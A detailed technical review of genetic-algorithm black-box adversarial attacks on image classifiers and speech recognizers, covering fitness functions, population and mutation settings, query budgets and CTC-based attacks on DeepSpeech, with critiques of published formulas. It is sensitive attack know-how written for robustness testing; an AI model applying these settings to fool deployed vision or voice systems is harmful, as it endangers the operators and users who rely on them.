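
fitness = attack term − λ × size of the perturbation

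The attack term can be any of the measures above. When the target is a spoken sentence, it can also be the negative CTC loss. Some attacks on speech transcripts keep several objectives separate instead of adding them.

The perturbation bound ε already limits the change to each pixel, so a tester who only needs a success within ε does not need a penalty on perturbation size. The penalty is useful for estimating how small a successful perturbation can be. However, it competes with the term that rewards a successful attack, and if its weight λ is too high, the fittest candidate is the unaltered image, which has no penalty.

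Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, deal with this by leaving the penalty out until the attack succeeds. Their main attack is untargeted. Its attack term, P, is the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the true class, which is a margin in plain probabilities. A candidate that still fails has fitness P. A successful one has fitness

P − λ × Z / Z_max

where Z is the size of its perturbation and Z_max is the largest size in the population when the attack first succeeded. Chen and colleagues write the weight as α and set it to 3.

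They also replaced L2 with a new measure of size. For each pixel, let d be the absolute change on the 0-to-1 scale and s(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), an S-shaped curve. The pixel contributes

s(15d − 3) − s(−3)

and Z is the sum over all pixels. Doubling a change from 0.1 to 0.2 more than triples its contribution, but doubling it again from 0.4 to 0.8 adds only 5%. The reasoning is that people barely notice differences between very faint dots or between very strong ones. The support for this is a set of nine example pictures, and Chen and colleagues use a different pair of constants (10 and 5.8) for judging images by eye than for guiding the search.

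In a test on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, the attack ran for 100 generations with each measure. Both versions succeeded on 96% of images after 5,000 queries, but the version using Z ended with perturbations 25% smaller, even when measured by L2. Halving a change of 0.1 cuts Z by 64% but L2 by only 50%, so at the same λ the fitness favours small changes more strongly with Z. L2 with a larger λ might have done as well, so the shape of the curve may not explain the difference.

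### What POBA-GA achieved, and two faults in its formulas

Chen and colleagues attacked 250 images on each of three ImageNet classifiers, with 50 candidates per generation.

| Classifier | Success rate | Queries to first success | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 96% | 536 | 3,786 |
| ResNet50 | 98% | 492 | 3,614 |
| Inception-v3 | 95% | 471 | 3,573 |

More than 85% of the queries were therefore used to improve an attack that had already succeeded. With λ = 10 and 54,000 queries, the reported per-pixel L2 size fell from between 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ in the main runs to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷. Because the penalty weight and the query budget both increased, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the stronger penalty.

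POBA-GA's 471 queries on Inception-v3 are not directly comparable with GenAttack's median of 11,081, because the tasks differ. GenAttack had to reach a randomly chosen class while changing no value by more than 0.05. POBA-GA accepted any wrong class and limited the perturbation mainly through its starting noise. Chen and colleagues mention maximum pixel changes of up to about 0.43.

A targeted version of the attack had success rates of 80% to 84% on 50 images. The attack term in its fitness function is the target class's probability minus the original class's, so it ignores every other class. A candidate with 30% for the target, 10% for the original and 60% for a third class scores 0.20 even though the classifier returns the third class, while a successful candidate with 45% for the target and 40% for the original scores only 0.05.

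For models that return only a label, Chen and colleagues estimated each probability by adding random noise to a candidate 100 times and counting the labels. Success on VGG19 fell to 73%. The reported total of 6,276 queries is hard to believe, since scoring one generation of 50 candidates this way should take 5,000. They write that the number of queries rose about a hundredfold, which would mean some 54,000.

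Two of the published formulas would harm the search if a tester copied them literally. POBA-GA computes a candidate's chance of selection as its fitness divided by the population's total fitness. Before the first success, every candidate's fitness is negative, so this formula favours the worse candidates, as does GenAttack's printed crossover rule. POBA-GA can still make progress because it keeps the best candidates from the parents and children combined.

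The other fault appears after the first success. Candidates that still fail receive no penalty, so their fitness can't fall below −1. A successful candidate with P = 0.1 and 80% of the maximum size scores 0.1 − 2.4 = −2.3. The survival step, if followed literally, would discard it and keep the failures. Given the reported results, the program presumably handled this differently. A safer rule is to rank every successful candidate above every failed one and compare the successful ones by size.

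The fitness can also shift gradually from rewarding the error to rewarding a smaller perturbation. *Optimistic Gradient Learning with Hessian Corrections for High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization* (2025) uses an S-shaped function to move the weight between these goals as the model's mistake becomes more secure. This avoids a sudden jump in fitness, but the tester has to choose where the switch happens and how steep it is.

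A tester can also leave size out of the fitness and shrink the perturbation afterwards. Zarzecki and Arabas took this approach in the local search they used to show that many different perturbations can succeed. The search raises randomly chosen pixel values, keeping each change that doesn't lower the objective, until the label changes. It then takes the altered values one at a time and uses a binary search to find the smallest change that keeps the image misclassified. The binary search takes about eight queries per value on a 256-step scale, so it needs relatively few queries for a perturbation of a few hundred values but very many for one that covers a whole ImageNet picture.

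### Seven optimizers and five penalty weights

Besides shrinking the result, a moderate penalty might help the attack succeed. Zarzecki and Arabas report that it did so for most of their optimizers. They compared a genetic algorithm with six other methods: differential evolution, three variants of it that adjust their own settings (JADE, SADE and SHADE), the grey wolf optimizer, and INFO, which moves candidates using weighted averages. All seven used the default settings of one software library, with a population of 500 and up to 500 iterations, or about 250,000 queries per image. The targets were a small network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet.

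The attack was untargeted, and the objective to maximize was

−log(probability of the true class) − λ × (size of the perturbation)

The paper defines size as the squared L2 norm, but the reported values fit plain L2. For the genetic algorithm at ε = 0.2 and λ = 100, the penalty would be about 560 with plain L2 and about 3,100 with squared L2. The reported objective is −579, which is close in magnitude to the plain L2 penalty. These values of λ are therefore better reused with plain L2.

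These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.2.

| Optimizer | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 57% | 97% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| SHADE | 56% | 90% | 77% | 73% | 71% |
| JADE | 55% | 82% | 74% | 73% | 73% |
| Differential evolution | 60% | 74% | 74% | 73% | 74% |
| SADE | 56% | 66% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Grey wolf | 10% | 62% | 79% | 78% | 79% |
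| INFO | 53% | 53% | 55% | 55% | 52% |

Zarzecki and Arabas rank the genetic algorithm and SHADE highest overall because both combined high success with small perturbations. They describe INFO as quick but limited, and grey wolf as the worst choice without a penalty. The ranking depends heavily on the penalty weight λ. The genetic algorithm ranks first at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, but sixth of seven at λ = 100, where grey wolf ranks first. The best weight also changes with the bound ε. At ε = 0.1, the genetic algorithm's success rate rose from 25% without a penalty to 61% at λ = 0.1 and 82% at λ = 1, then fell to 34% at λ = 100.

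The ImageNet experiments used only λ = 0 and λ = 0.1. The penalty raised the genetic algorithm's success rate from 55% to 90% at ε = 0.1 and from 85% to 100% at ε = 0.2. No optimizer succeeded at ε = 0.01.

The samples are small. Every CIFAR-10 percentage is a multiple of 1/77 and every ImageNet percentage is a multiple of 1/20, which implies about 77 and 20 images. On CIFAR-10 at λ = 0.1, the genetic algorithm therefore beat SHADE by 75 images to 69. On ImageNet at ε = 0.1, with the same λ, it beat four of the other methods by 90% to 80%, a difference of two images. Zarzecki and Arabas describe 100 runs per image, but the percentages don't show the finer steps that counting every run separately would produce.

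The results without a penalty (λ = 0) are more doubtful, because the average count to first success on CIFAR-10 is 1.0 with no variation for every optimizer at ε = 0.1 and 0.2. These counts must be iterations, although the paper calls them queries. If they were queries, the successes at λ = 0.1, which came after an average of 4.2 for the genetic algorithm, would also fall within the first 500 random candidates, before the penalty could have any effect. The 57% success rate at λ = 0 therefore seems to be the share of images fooled by the first batch of random noise, with no more fooled in later iterations.

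A working search should have done better than 57% without the penalty. The genetic algorithm's average best objective was 1.69 without the penalty and 2.63 with λ = 0.1, even though a penalty can only lower the score of any given perturbation. Something, such as a program fault or a stopping rule, apparently kept the unpenalized runs from searching properly. The rise from 57% to 97% may therefore reflect the difference between random noise and a genetic search rather than the effect of the penalty.

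The penalty had little effect on the size of the genetic algorithm's successful perturbations. Their root-mean-square change per value was 0.111 at λ = 0, 0.112 at λ = 0.1 and 0.101 at λ = 100. The starting noise, uniform between −0.2 and +0.2, has a root-mean-square of 0.115, so even the heaviest penalty made the perturbations only about 13% smaller than that noise. These sizes don't support Zarzecki and Arabas's suggestion that the penalty helps the genetic algorithm by drawing the population towards perturbations that are both successful and small.

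The bound of ε = 0.2 is also large, allowing a change of 51 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, four times what GenAttack used on CIFAR-10. With a bound this large, any test of a penalty needs a random baseline that uses the same number of queries to try fresh noise within the same ε, without selection.

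## Spending a limited number of queries: population, mutation, crossover and search dimension

A larger population gives the attack more variety to select from, but each extra candidate uses one more query in every generation. If the program reuses the elite's saved score, Q queries allow about Q / (N − 1) generations with a population of N. With 10,000 queries, that is 2,000 generations for six candidates and about 200 for 50.

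### Population size

Each additional child in a generation adds less to the expected improvement than the one before. Suppose every child is a mutated copy of the elite, and mutation changes its fitness by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each generation gains the best child's improvement, or nothing if every child is worse than the elite. The average gains per generation are as follows.

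| Children per generation | Gain per generation | Gain per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.045 |

Producing one child per generation uses queries most efficiently here, and this doesn't depend on the bell curve. An attack that tests children one at a time can add their improvements together, as long as one doesn't spoil the next, and the sum is at least as large as the largest single improvement. A population therefore needs some other advantage to be worth its queries. It may allow crossover to combine good changes, or preserve an alternative when the elite gets stuck. It also saves time, because a graphics processor can score a whole generation at once.

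Alzantot and colleagues chose GenAttack's population size of six after testing several sizes on 20 images. They found that, on average, larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries to succeed, and they describe six as a reasonable balance. A smaller population may therefore use fewer queries, and a tester who doesn't mind slower runs could try two or three. Twenty images is also a small sample, since one or two difficult images can dominate the averages.

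*EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) reports figures for a similar trade-off. EvoBA is an untargeted attack that uses only mutation and limits the number of pixels changed but not the size of each change. In each generation, it picks a pixel at random and makes G copies of the current image, each with a different random value for that pixel. It then continues from the copy for which the classifier gives the true class the lowest probability. The attack succeeded on all 200 MNIST digits at each value of G tested.

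| Children per generation (G) | Mean queries | Generations (queries / G) | Mean pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 301 | 30 | 29 |
| 20 | 549 | 27 | 27 |
| 40 | 894 | 22 | 22 |

Quadrupling the number of children per generation in EvoBA reduced the number of generations by only a quarter, so the number of queries tripled. The trade-off is probably milder for GenAttack, because its children differ from one another at many pixels. EvoBA's children in one generation all change the same pixel, so 40 children test 40 grey values for a pixel that may not matter.

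EvoBA's larger generations produce smaller perturbations but use more queries. On 50 ImageNet photographs, going from 15 children per generation to 20 cut the number of changed values from 247 to 211 and raised the mean query count from 1,242 to 1,413. The smaller perturbations don't help a tester who only needs a success within a fixed query limit. Query counts were also skewed. With 15 children, the median was 728.5, well below the mean.

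Changing more pixels at once also reduced the number of queries. With 20 children, altering two pixels per generation instead of one cut the MNIST mean from 549 queries to 313, while the number of changed pixels rose only from 27 to 31. The reported mean for two pixels and 30 children is lower, at 265 queries, but it is inconsistent with the reported number of changed pixels. That many queries allow about nine generations, which can change about 18 pixels, but the reported average is 38.6.

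### Mutation probability and range

GenAttack starts its ImageNet attack with frequent, large mutations and reduces both when progress stalls:

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9^k)

α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9^k)

Here k is the number of stalls so far, and a stall is 100 consecutive generations without an improvement in the elite's fitness.

| Stalls (k) | ρ | α | Largest single mutation at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
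| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |

Early in the search, few of the elite's values are useful, so a large random change does little harm. Later, a change that large would undo much of what the search has found. The typical L2 size of a mutation falls to about a sixth of its initial value between the first row and the last.

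The rule acts slowly. α reaches its minimum after 10 stalls, but ρ needs 16 to reach its minimum of 0.1, because 0.5 × 0.9^15 is 0.103. Sixteen stalls take at least 1,600 generations, or 9,600 queries with six candidates (8,000 if the program saves the elite's score). The median successful attack on Inception-v3 uses 11,081 queries, so it would have to spend most of its generations making no progress before ρ reached 0.1. Most successful attacks probably end with ρ well above that, and the minimum matters mainly for difficult images. The released code may reduce the rates sooner, since it can record a stall while the fitness is still rising.

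Alzantot and colleagues found that this schedule needed fewer queries than any of the several fixed values of ρ they tested. Momentum mutation, which some attacks on speech recognizers use, instead raises the mutation probability when progress slows.

A schedule can also depend on the number of queries used. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) describes QuEry Attack, which mutates one square block at a time. In each colour channel, it shifts the block up or down by 2ε and clips the result, so values already at one end of the bound either stay there or jump to the other end. The square covers 10% of the image at first, and its area halves after 40, 200, 800 and 4,000 queries, with further cuts later. On a 224×224 image, the first three cuts reduce the side from 71 pixels to 50, then 35,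 then 25.

Lapid and colleagues modelled this schedule on Square Attack, which has a single candidate and can mutate it after every query. QuEry Attack has 70 candidates and scores them all before it mutates any. By then it has used more than 40 queries, so if the program follows the description, it never uses the largest square. A tester who copies a schedule from another attack should first convert it from queries to generations.

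*Image Adversarial Example Generation Method Based on Adaptive Parameter Adjustable Differential Evolution* adds a decreasing crossover probability to the one-pixel attack, which originally had no crossover. In differential evolution, this probability sets how many of a child's values come from the mutated candidate rather than the parent. Lowering it therefore has much the same effect as lowering ρ in GenAttack.

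### Searching a smaller grid

On ImageNet, each GenAttack candidate is a 96×96 grid of noise with three colour values per cell, or 27,648 numbers instead of the 268,203 needed for full-size noise. Crossover and mutation act on this grid. To score a candidate, the program enlarges its grid to 299×299, adds the result to the photograph and queries the classifier.

The enlargement is bilinear, meaning each pixel gets a weighted average of the four nearest cells, with more weight on the closer ones. For example, a pixel a quarter of the way along the line from a cell at +0.04 to a neighboring cell at −0.02 gets 0.75 × 0.04 − 0.25 × 0.02 = +0.025. Each cell corresponds to an area of about 9.7 pixels.

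The smaller grid helps if neighbouring pixels tend to affect the score in the same direction, because noise shared by those pixels adds up, while independent noise mostly cancels out. If b neighbouring pixels have identical effects, shared noise changes the score in proportion to b, and independent noise typically changes it in proportion to √b. For 9.7 pixels, shared noise therefore has about 3.1 times the effect. The advantage disappears if the effects vary at random from pixel to pixel. Evolution strategies that use square tiles of constant noise rely on the same property of neighbouring pixels.

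The grid can't represent fine patterns, so an attack may fail on it even though an adversarial example exists within ε. Alzantot and colleagues report that using the grid didn't reduce their success rate. A tester can check whether it reduces the success rate on another model by rerunning some of the failed images at full resolution.

The attack was run on 100 ImageNet photographs with both the grid and the falling mutation rates, and again with neither. For Inception-v3, the two changes cut the median from 97,493 queries to 11,081, a factor of 8.8, and the attack succeeded on every image either way. On a version of the network trained to resist attacks, the median fell from 163,995 to 21,966. These results don't show how much of the saving came from the grid and how much from the mutation schedule.

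If the published comparison used the settings in Alzantot's README, the full attack also began with larger and more frequent mutations, changing half of its values while the simpler version changed 1 in 200. Some of the saving could then come from that start rather than from reducing the mutations later. The simpler version would also have started from nearly identical candidates, because the released code creates these when ρ is that low.

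The program has separate options for the grid (`resize_dim`) and the schedule (`adaptive`), so a tester can measure the effect of each with four sets of runs: neither, the grid alone, the schedule alone, and both. A fifth set, with the grid and a fixed ρ of about 0.3, would show how much of the schedule's benefit comes from the falling rates.

### Whether crossover helps

Crossover uses no extra queries in GenAttack, because the program has to score each child anyway. The same queries could instead go to mutated copies of the elite, so crossover is worthwhile only if children with two parents turn out better than those copies. Alzantot and colleagues don't report a version of GenAttack without crossover for comparison.

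A simple model suggests that any benefit from crossover comes early. Suppose each noise value contributes independently to the fitness, and a child takes each value from either parent with equal probability. The child's expected fitness is then the average of its parents' fitness, so crossover brings no gain on average. But it makes the children more varied, which helps because selection keeps the best of them.

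In the first generation, crossover adds much more variety than mutation. If the spread of fitness in the starting population is 1, crossing two candidates gives children a spread of about 0.71, while mutation at GenAttack's starting ImageNet settings gives 0.28. In the worked example of one generation, crossover alone moved child A from the elite's fitness of −0.8 to −0.2, and mutation added only 0.1. In later generations, most candidates descend from the same recent elite. If both parents are mutated copies of one candidate, crossover increases the children's spread by only about 22% over mutation alone.

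Later attacks use a range of operators. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) presents QuScore. The last row describes the attack from *An improved genetic algorithm and its application in neural network adversarial attack* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2022).

| Attack | Population | Crossover | Mutation | Limit |
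|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuScore | 5 | Takes each value from the fitter parent with probability 0.7 | Flips the sign of about 1 value in 10,000 | 50,000 queries |
| QuEry Attack | 70 | Swaps the stretch between two random points in the flattened images | Shifts a square block | 42,000 or 84,000 queries |
| EvoBA | 1 parent, 10 to 40 children | None | Gives one or two pixels random values | 2,000 to 10,000 queries |
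| Improved genetic algorithm | 100 | Tries every cut point and keeps the best child | Flips 2.5% of pixels in the first half of the image and 5% in the second | 99 to 999 generations |

#### Microbial attacks

*MGAAttack* (2020) reports needing 16 queries for an untargeted attack on VGG19, with a success rate above 99.90% on ImageNet. The attack uses a microbial genetic algorithm, which replaces one candidate at a time. It crosses two randomly chosen candidates, mutates the child and puts it in the place of the less fit parent. If the program stores its scores, each step uses one query whatever the population size, so a larger population needs extra queries only at the start. This removes most of the trade-off in GenAttack's design. Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024), in *From Attack to Defense*, describe the mutation as multiplying randomly chosen values of the perturbation by −1.

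However, MGAAttack starts from perturbations that already fool another model, and these often work on the target too. QuScore, which uses the same type of algorithm, shows how much the starting perturbations can matter. Abdukhamidov and colleagues designed it to cause a misclassification while barely changing the heat map that explains the classifier's decision. They generated the five starting candidates with a white-box attack on a different network, then tested QuScore on 1,000 images from each of three datasets.

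The median was 5 queries, the same as the population size, so at least half of the attacks succeeded with a starting candidate, before any crossover or mutation. The means on ImageNet were between 158 and 480 queries, so attacks that needed more than five averaged at least 300 to 950. The genetic search helped on those harder images, but the results don't separate the effect of crossover from that of mutation. For the same reason, MGAAttack's 16 queries are weak evidence for crossover.

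#### QuEry Attack

Lapid and colleagues tried crossover with one cut point and with two, and chose two because it performed better, but they give no figures and don't report a run without crossover. Their pseudocode adds three children to the next generation for each pair of parents, and one of the three is made by crossover without mutation. About a third of the queries after the first generation therefore evaluate children made by crossover alone.

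The attack chooses each parent from a population of 70 by drawing 25 candidates at random and taking the fittest. About 90% of parents therefore come from the five fittest candidates, so the population is less diverse than one would expect from its size.

As with QuScore, much of the attack's success came from the starting candidates. Each one adds vertical stripes at +ε or −ε to the image, a pattern that often fools convolutional networks. In 18 of the 26 combinations of dataset, model and ε, the median was below 70 queries, so the attack succeeded within the first generation on at least half of the images. With ε at 12/255 on ImageNet, the medians were 22, 13 and 1.

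The results at ε = 6/255 are more useful, because the search there usually had to continue past the first generation. They also allow a rough test of whether the population and crossover help, since Square Attack uses similar stripes and squares but only one candidate and no crossover. Lapid and colleagues ran both attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs.

| Classifier | QuEry Attack: success rate, median queries | Square Attack: success rate, median queries |
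|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 99.5%, 276 | 99.0%, 263 |
| ResNet-50 | 100%, 211 | 99.0%, 248 |
| VGG-16 | 100%, 77 | 100%, 86 |

The differences on ImageNet are small. On CIFAR-10 at the same ε, they are larger but inconsistent, with QuEry Attack succeeding less often on Inception-v3 (91% against 95.5%) and more often on ResNet-50 (99% against 87%). The attacks also differ in fitness function and mutation schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crossover. But if crossover saved a large share of the queries, there would probably be a clearer advantage on ImageNet.

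#### Testing every cut point

Yang and colleagues use fitness to choose the crossover point. Their program joins the first part of one parent to the last part of the other at every possible point, scores each result and keeps the best. For a 28×28 image, this takes 784 queries per child and 78,400 per generation of 100. GenAttack's limit of 100,000 queries on MNIST would cover little more than one generation.

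Many of those queries are wasted, because moving the cut by one pixel changes the child only if the parents differ at that pixel. Every pixel in this experiment's images is either black or white, so two random parents agree on about half of their pixels, and about half of the 784 children are identical to the one before.

Yang and colleagues report that one evolved image reached 99.98% confidence as a "2" after 99 generations, while another reached only 78.84% as a "6". According to the pseudocode, 99 generations take about 7.8 million queries. Most of these runs started from random black-and-white images, with no original to stay close to, so they produced fooling images rather than adversarial examples.

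The method also did better than a standard genetic algorithm on most of the mathematical test functions, but with 30 variables it used roughly 30 times as many evaluations. Both ran for the same number of generations, and the method evaluates about 30 children for each one it keeps. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the new crossover is more efficient.

EvoBA uses no crossover and succeeded on all 50 of its ImageNet photographs, although its task was untargeted and it could change individual pixels by large amounts. So crossover is not essential, but this evidence is too indirect to show whether it helps GenAttack's harder targeted search. A tester can find out by making every child a mutated copy of the elite and rerunning the attack on the same images, with the same mutation settings and query limit.

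### Settings for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries

The published settings come from different attacks with different limits, so most of this procedure is inference. It assumes a GenAttack-style program that saves the elite's score.

1. Set aside 20 to 50 correctly classified images for tuning, and leave them out of the final success rate.
2. Try random candidates first. On CIFAR-10, Ilie and colleagues found that a purely random attack, which changes many pixels at once, did better than EvoBA with fewer than 112 queries, and it eventually succeeded on 69.5% of images. A genetic search should beat a baseline of this kind by a clear margin.
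3. Adjust the length of a stall to the budget. If ρ is to reach its minimum halfway through a budget of Q queries, a stall should last Q / (32 × (N − 1)) generations. The published 100 generations can serve as an upper limit.
4. Compare settings by the share of images that succeed within the budget. A median over successes alone can make a weak attack look fast, because it leaves out every image on which the attack failed.

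These are starting points for ImageNet-sized images. The population of six, the 96×96 grid and the 100-generation stall are GenAttack's published values, and the other suggestions are inferred.

| Setting | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6, then 12 to 20 for images that resist |
| Generations with six candidates | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
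| Starting candidates | Stripes, or perturbations from another model | Uniform noise | Uniform noise |
| Generations per stall | 6 | 60 | 100 |
| Grid | 48×48 and 96×96, compared on the tuning images | 96×96 | 96×96, then full resolution for failures |

A budget of **1,000 queries** suits untargeted attacks and small images. GenAttack's median for targeted success was 996 queries on MNIST and 804 on CIFAR-10, so about half of those successful attacks would finish within the budget. Few targeted attacks on ImageNet would. The published stall rule helps very little, because the run ends before a second stall can take effect, so ρ falls only from 0.5 to 0.45.

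An attack's failure within a limited number of queries is weak evidence that a model is robust. Juraev and colleagues ran MGAAttack with a limit of 1,000 queries and an ε of 0.047 on ResNet, VGG and DenseNet models of different depths. Within each family, attacks on deeper networks succeeded less often and took more queries, which they interpret as greater robustness. But some of the failed attacks might have succeeded with more queries, so supporting that conclusion would require running the attack on the failed images with a higher limit.

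A budget of 10,000 queries is slightly below GenAttack's median query count on Inception-v3, so a targeted attack with the published settings would succeed on a little under half of the images. Tuning matters most at this budget, because a modest reduction in the queries needed per image turns many failures into successes. However, testing four settings on 20 images could use 800,000 queries, which a tester who pays for each query should include in the total.

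With **100,000 queries**, GenAttack should succeed on most ImageNet photographs if it uses both the grid and the schedule, but on only about half without them. If the attack on an image has failed after 50,000 queries, the tester can use the other half on a new start with fresh noise, at full resolution or with a larger population. If a plot of success rate against number of queries is still rising at 100,000, some of the remaining failures are probably due to the limit.

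## Attacking speech recognizers that return scores: single commands and DeepSpeech

The genetic attack needs few changes to work on single spoken commands. A keyword spotter, a small model that detects a handful of words, returns a probability for each word, just as an image classifier does for each class. The candidates are recordings instead of images. A one-second clip sampled 16,000 times per second has 16,000 values, about five times as many as a CIFAR-10 image and about 6% as many as a photograph for Inception-v3.

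### The attack on a keyword spotter

Alzantot and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that correctly labels about 90% of the clips in Speech Commands, a dataset of 65,000 one-second recordings of words such as "yes", "no", "stop" and "go". The fitness is the target word's score, and selection, crossover and mutation work much as they do in GenAttack. However, in the published pseudocode, every member of the next generation is a mutated child, so the best score can fall. A tester who reuses this design should add an elite by copying the best member unchanged into the next generation.

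To limit the noise, the attack changes only the 8 lowest bits of each 16-bit audio sample, in a random subset of the samples. Samples range from −32,768 to 32,767, so each can move by at most 255, or 0.8% of full scale. The limit is the same for loud and quiet recordings, which makes the noise much easier to hear in quiet ones. The noise stays at least 38 decibels (dB) below the peak in a word that peaks at 20,000, but can come within 12 dB in one that peaks at 1,000. The pseudocode has no clipping step, so a tester should add one that keeps each sample within 255 of the original.

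Alzantot and colleagues picked 500 clips at random, 50 for each of ten words, and tried to make the recognizer label each clip as each of the other nine words. They limited each attempt to 500 iterations. Of the 4,500 attempts, 87% succeeded, with a median time of 37 seconds on one graphics processor. When any wrong word counted as a success, the rate was 100%. The population size is given only in the released code, so readers need the code to convert the 500 iterations into a number of queries.

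It is also unclear whether the 500 clips included some that the model already misclassified. The paper describes the attack as starting from a correctly classified clip, but says only that the clips were selected at random. At 90% accuracy, the model would have misclassified about 50 of them before any attack. Those would count as successes for the untargeted attack, but could add only about one percentage point to the targeted result.

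In a listening test, 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips. They chose the original word for 89%, the target word for 0.6% and something else for 9.4%. The paper doesn't report how often listeners mislabel unaltered clips. Some of these crowd-sourced recordings may be hard to understand even without the added noise, so the noise may not have caused all the mistakes.

### The audio front end and its gradient

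Most keyword spotters and speech recognizers of that period worked on compact features computed from the waveform. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2022) describe the usual steps in *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems*. The front end boosts the high frequencies, cuts the recording into frames of about 25 milliseconds and tapers the ends of each frame. A Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency the frame contains. A bank of filters, spaced to imitate human hearing, pools those frequencies into bands, and a final transform turns the band energies into a few numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

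Alzantot and colleagues called this front end non-differentiable in January 2018. That same month, in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) computed gradients from a speech recognizer's output back through the front end to the individual audio samples. They attacked 100 recordings with ten target sentences each and succeeded every time. On average, the loudest point of the noise was 31 dB below the loudest point of the speech.

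The front end makes the gradient harder to use. Carlini and Wagner found that a single large step along the gradient, which can be enough to fool an image classifier, doesn't produce a chosen sentence. The loss falls at first, then levels off well short of the target. They attribute this to the front end and the recurrent layers after it, which make the output a highly non-linear function of the waveform. Their attack instead takes up to 5,000 small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

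The keyword attack is therefore good evidence of what an attacker can do without the model's weights, but it doesn't show that attacking speech recognizers requires a gradient-free search.

### When the noise and the speech are out of step

The keyword attack produces a file in which every noise value lines up with a particular audio sample. Someone who plays the noise from a loudspeaker while another person talks cannot control that alignment. Ishida and Ono (2020), in *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, shifted the noise from the earlier attack relative to the speech. The model's confidence in the correct word was low when there was almost no lag, but it recovered quickly with even a small lag.

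They then evolved noise for a keyword spotter that works at any lag. The search scores each candidate at nine lags of up to half a second in either direction and minimizes three quantities:

- the average confidence in the correct word across the lags
- the standard deviation of that confidence
- the distance between the front-end features of the speech with and without the noise.

The standard deviation matters because an attack with a good average can still fail at a few lags. For the word "down", Ishida and Ono compared two candidates with the same average. The one with the larger standard deviation failed at lags of about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, while the other worked at every lag. Optimizing for the worst lag would also address the problem, but they rejected that because the objective is less smooth and can miss small improvements.

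Testing lags of up to half a second in each direction is enough because the words last one second. If an attacker plays the noise in a loop, a lag of 0.7 seconds is the same as one of −0.3. Ishida and Ono report noise that works at every tested lag for six of the ten words. They counted a lag as successful if confidence in the correct word fell below 0.49. This doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, since a word with a confidence of 0.45 can still be the model's first choice.

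The robustness may also have required louder noise. Ishida and Ono chose which candidates to compare by their average and standard deviation, ignoring the third quantity, and they report no listening test. The search also takes many queries. With a population of 100 and 2,000 generations, scoring every candidate at nine lags would take up to 1.8 million queries for one word. A tester who only feeds files to a model can skip this search, but the result then isn't a sound basis for predicting what happens in a room.

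### Why sentences are harder

DeepSpeech is an open-source speech recognizer that Baidu designed and Mozilla implemented. It divides audio into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for each of 28 symbols (the letters, the space and a "blank"), rather than choosing from ten labels. A two-second clip has 100 frames, so there are 28^100 possible symbol sequences. The model doesn't return a single score for a phrase like "open the door" that an attack could use as its fitness.

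Connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, provides one. It turns a sequence of symbols into text in two steps: merge neighbouring duplicates, then delete the blanks. Many sequences, called alignments, therefore give the same text. The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, one from each frame. The probability of a phrase is the sum over all its alignments, and the CTC loss is minus the logarithm of that sum:

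CTC loss = −log Σ (probability of each alignment of the phrase)

An algorithm can compute the sum efficiently without listing the alignments. For a short example, take a clip of three frames and the target "no", with "–" for the blank. Two candidates, A and B, give these probabilities:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | n 0.6, o 0.1, – 0.3 | n 0.3, o 0.3, – 0.4 | n 0.1, o 0.5, – 0.4 |
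| Candidate B | n 0.9, o 0, – 0.1 | n 0.1, o 0.4, – 0.5 | n 0, o 0.4, – 0.6 |

Five alignments produce "no":

| Alignment | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| n n o | 0.090 | 0.036 |
| n o o | 0.090 | 0.144 |
| – n o | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| n – o | 0.120 | 0.180 |
| n o – | 0.072 | 0.216 |
| **Total** | **0.417** | **0.580** |
| **CTC loss** | **0.87** | **0.54** |

Candidate B has the lower loss, so a genetic attack would rank it above A. Whether B succeeds depends on how the recognizer turns the frames into text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame, so A gives "n – o", which becomes "no", and B gives "n – –", which becomes only "n". A decoder that compares whole phrases would return "no" for B as well, because the probabilities of the alignments of "n" add up to only 0.33. Beam search approximates such a decoder by following many partial alignments at once. The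 attack should use the same decoder as the deployed system and check every candidate's transcript, not only the fittest candidate's.

CTC loss also keeps falling as letters that are already right become more certain. In Carlini and Wagner's example, the target is "ABCD" and the current transcript is "ABCX". Only the last letter has to change, but making the "A" more certain also lowers the loss. They added a second stage that holds the alignment fixed and stops lowering the loss for a symbol once it is the most likely one in its frame. This made the noise 7 dB quieter on average, but success was then guaranteed only with greedy decoding. The choice between a log ratio and a margin for images involves the same trade-off. Someone adapting a genetic attack could try a similar second stage near the end of the search.

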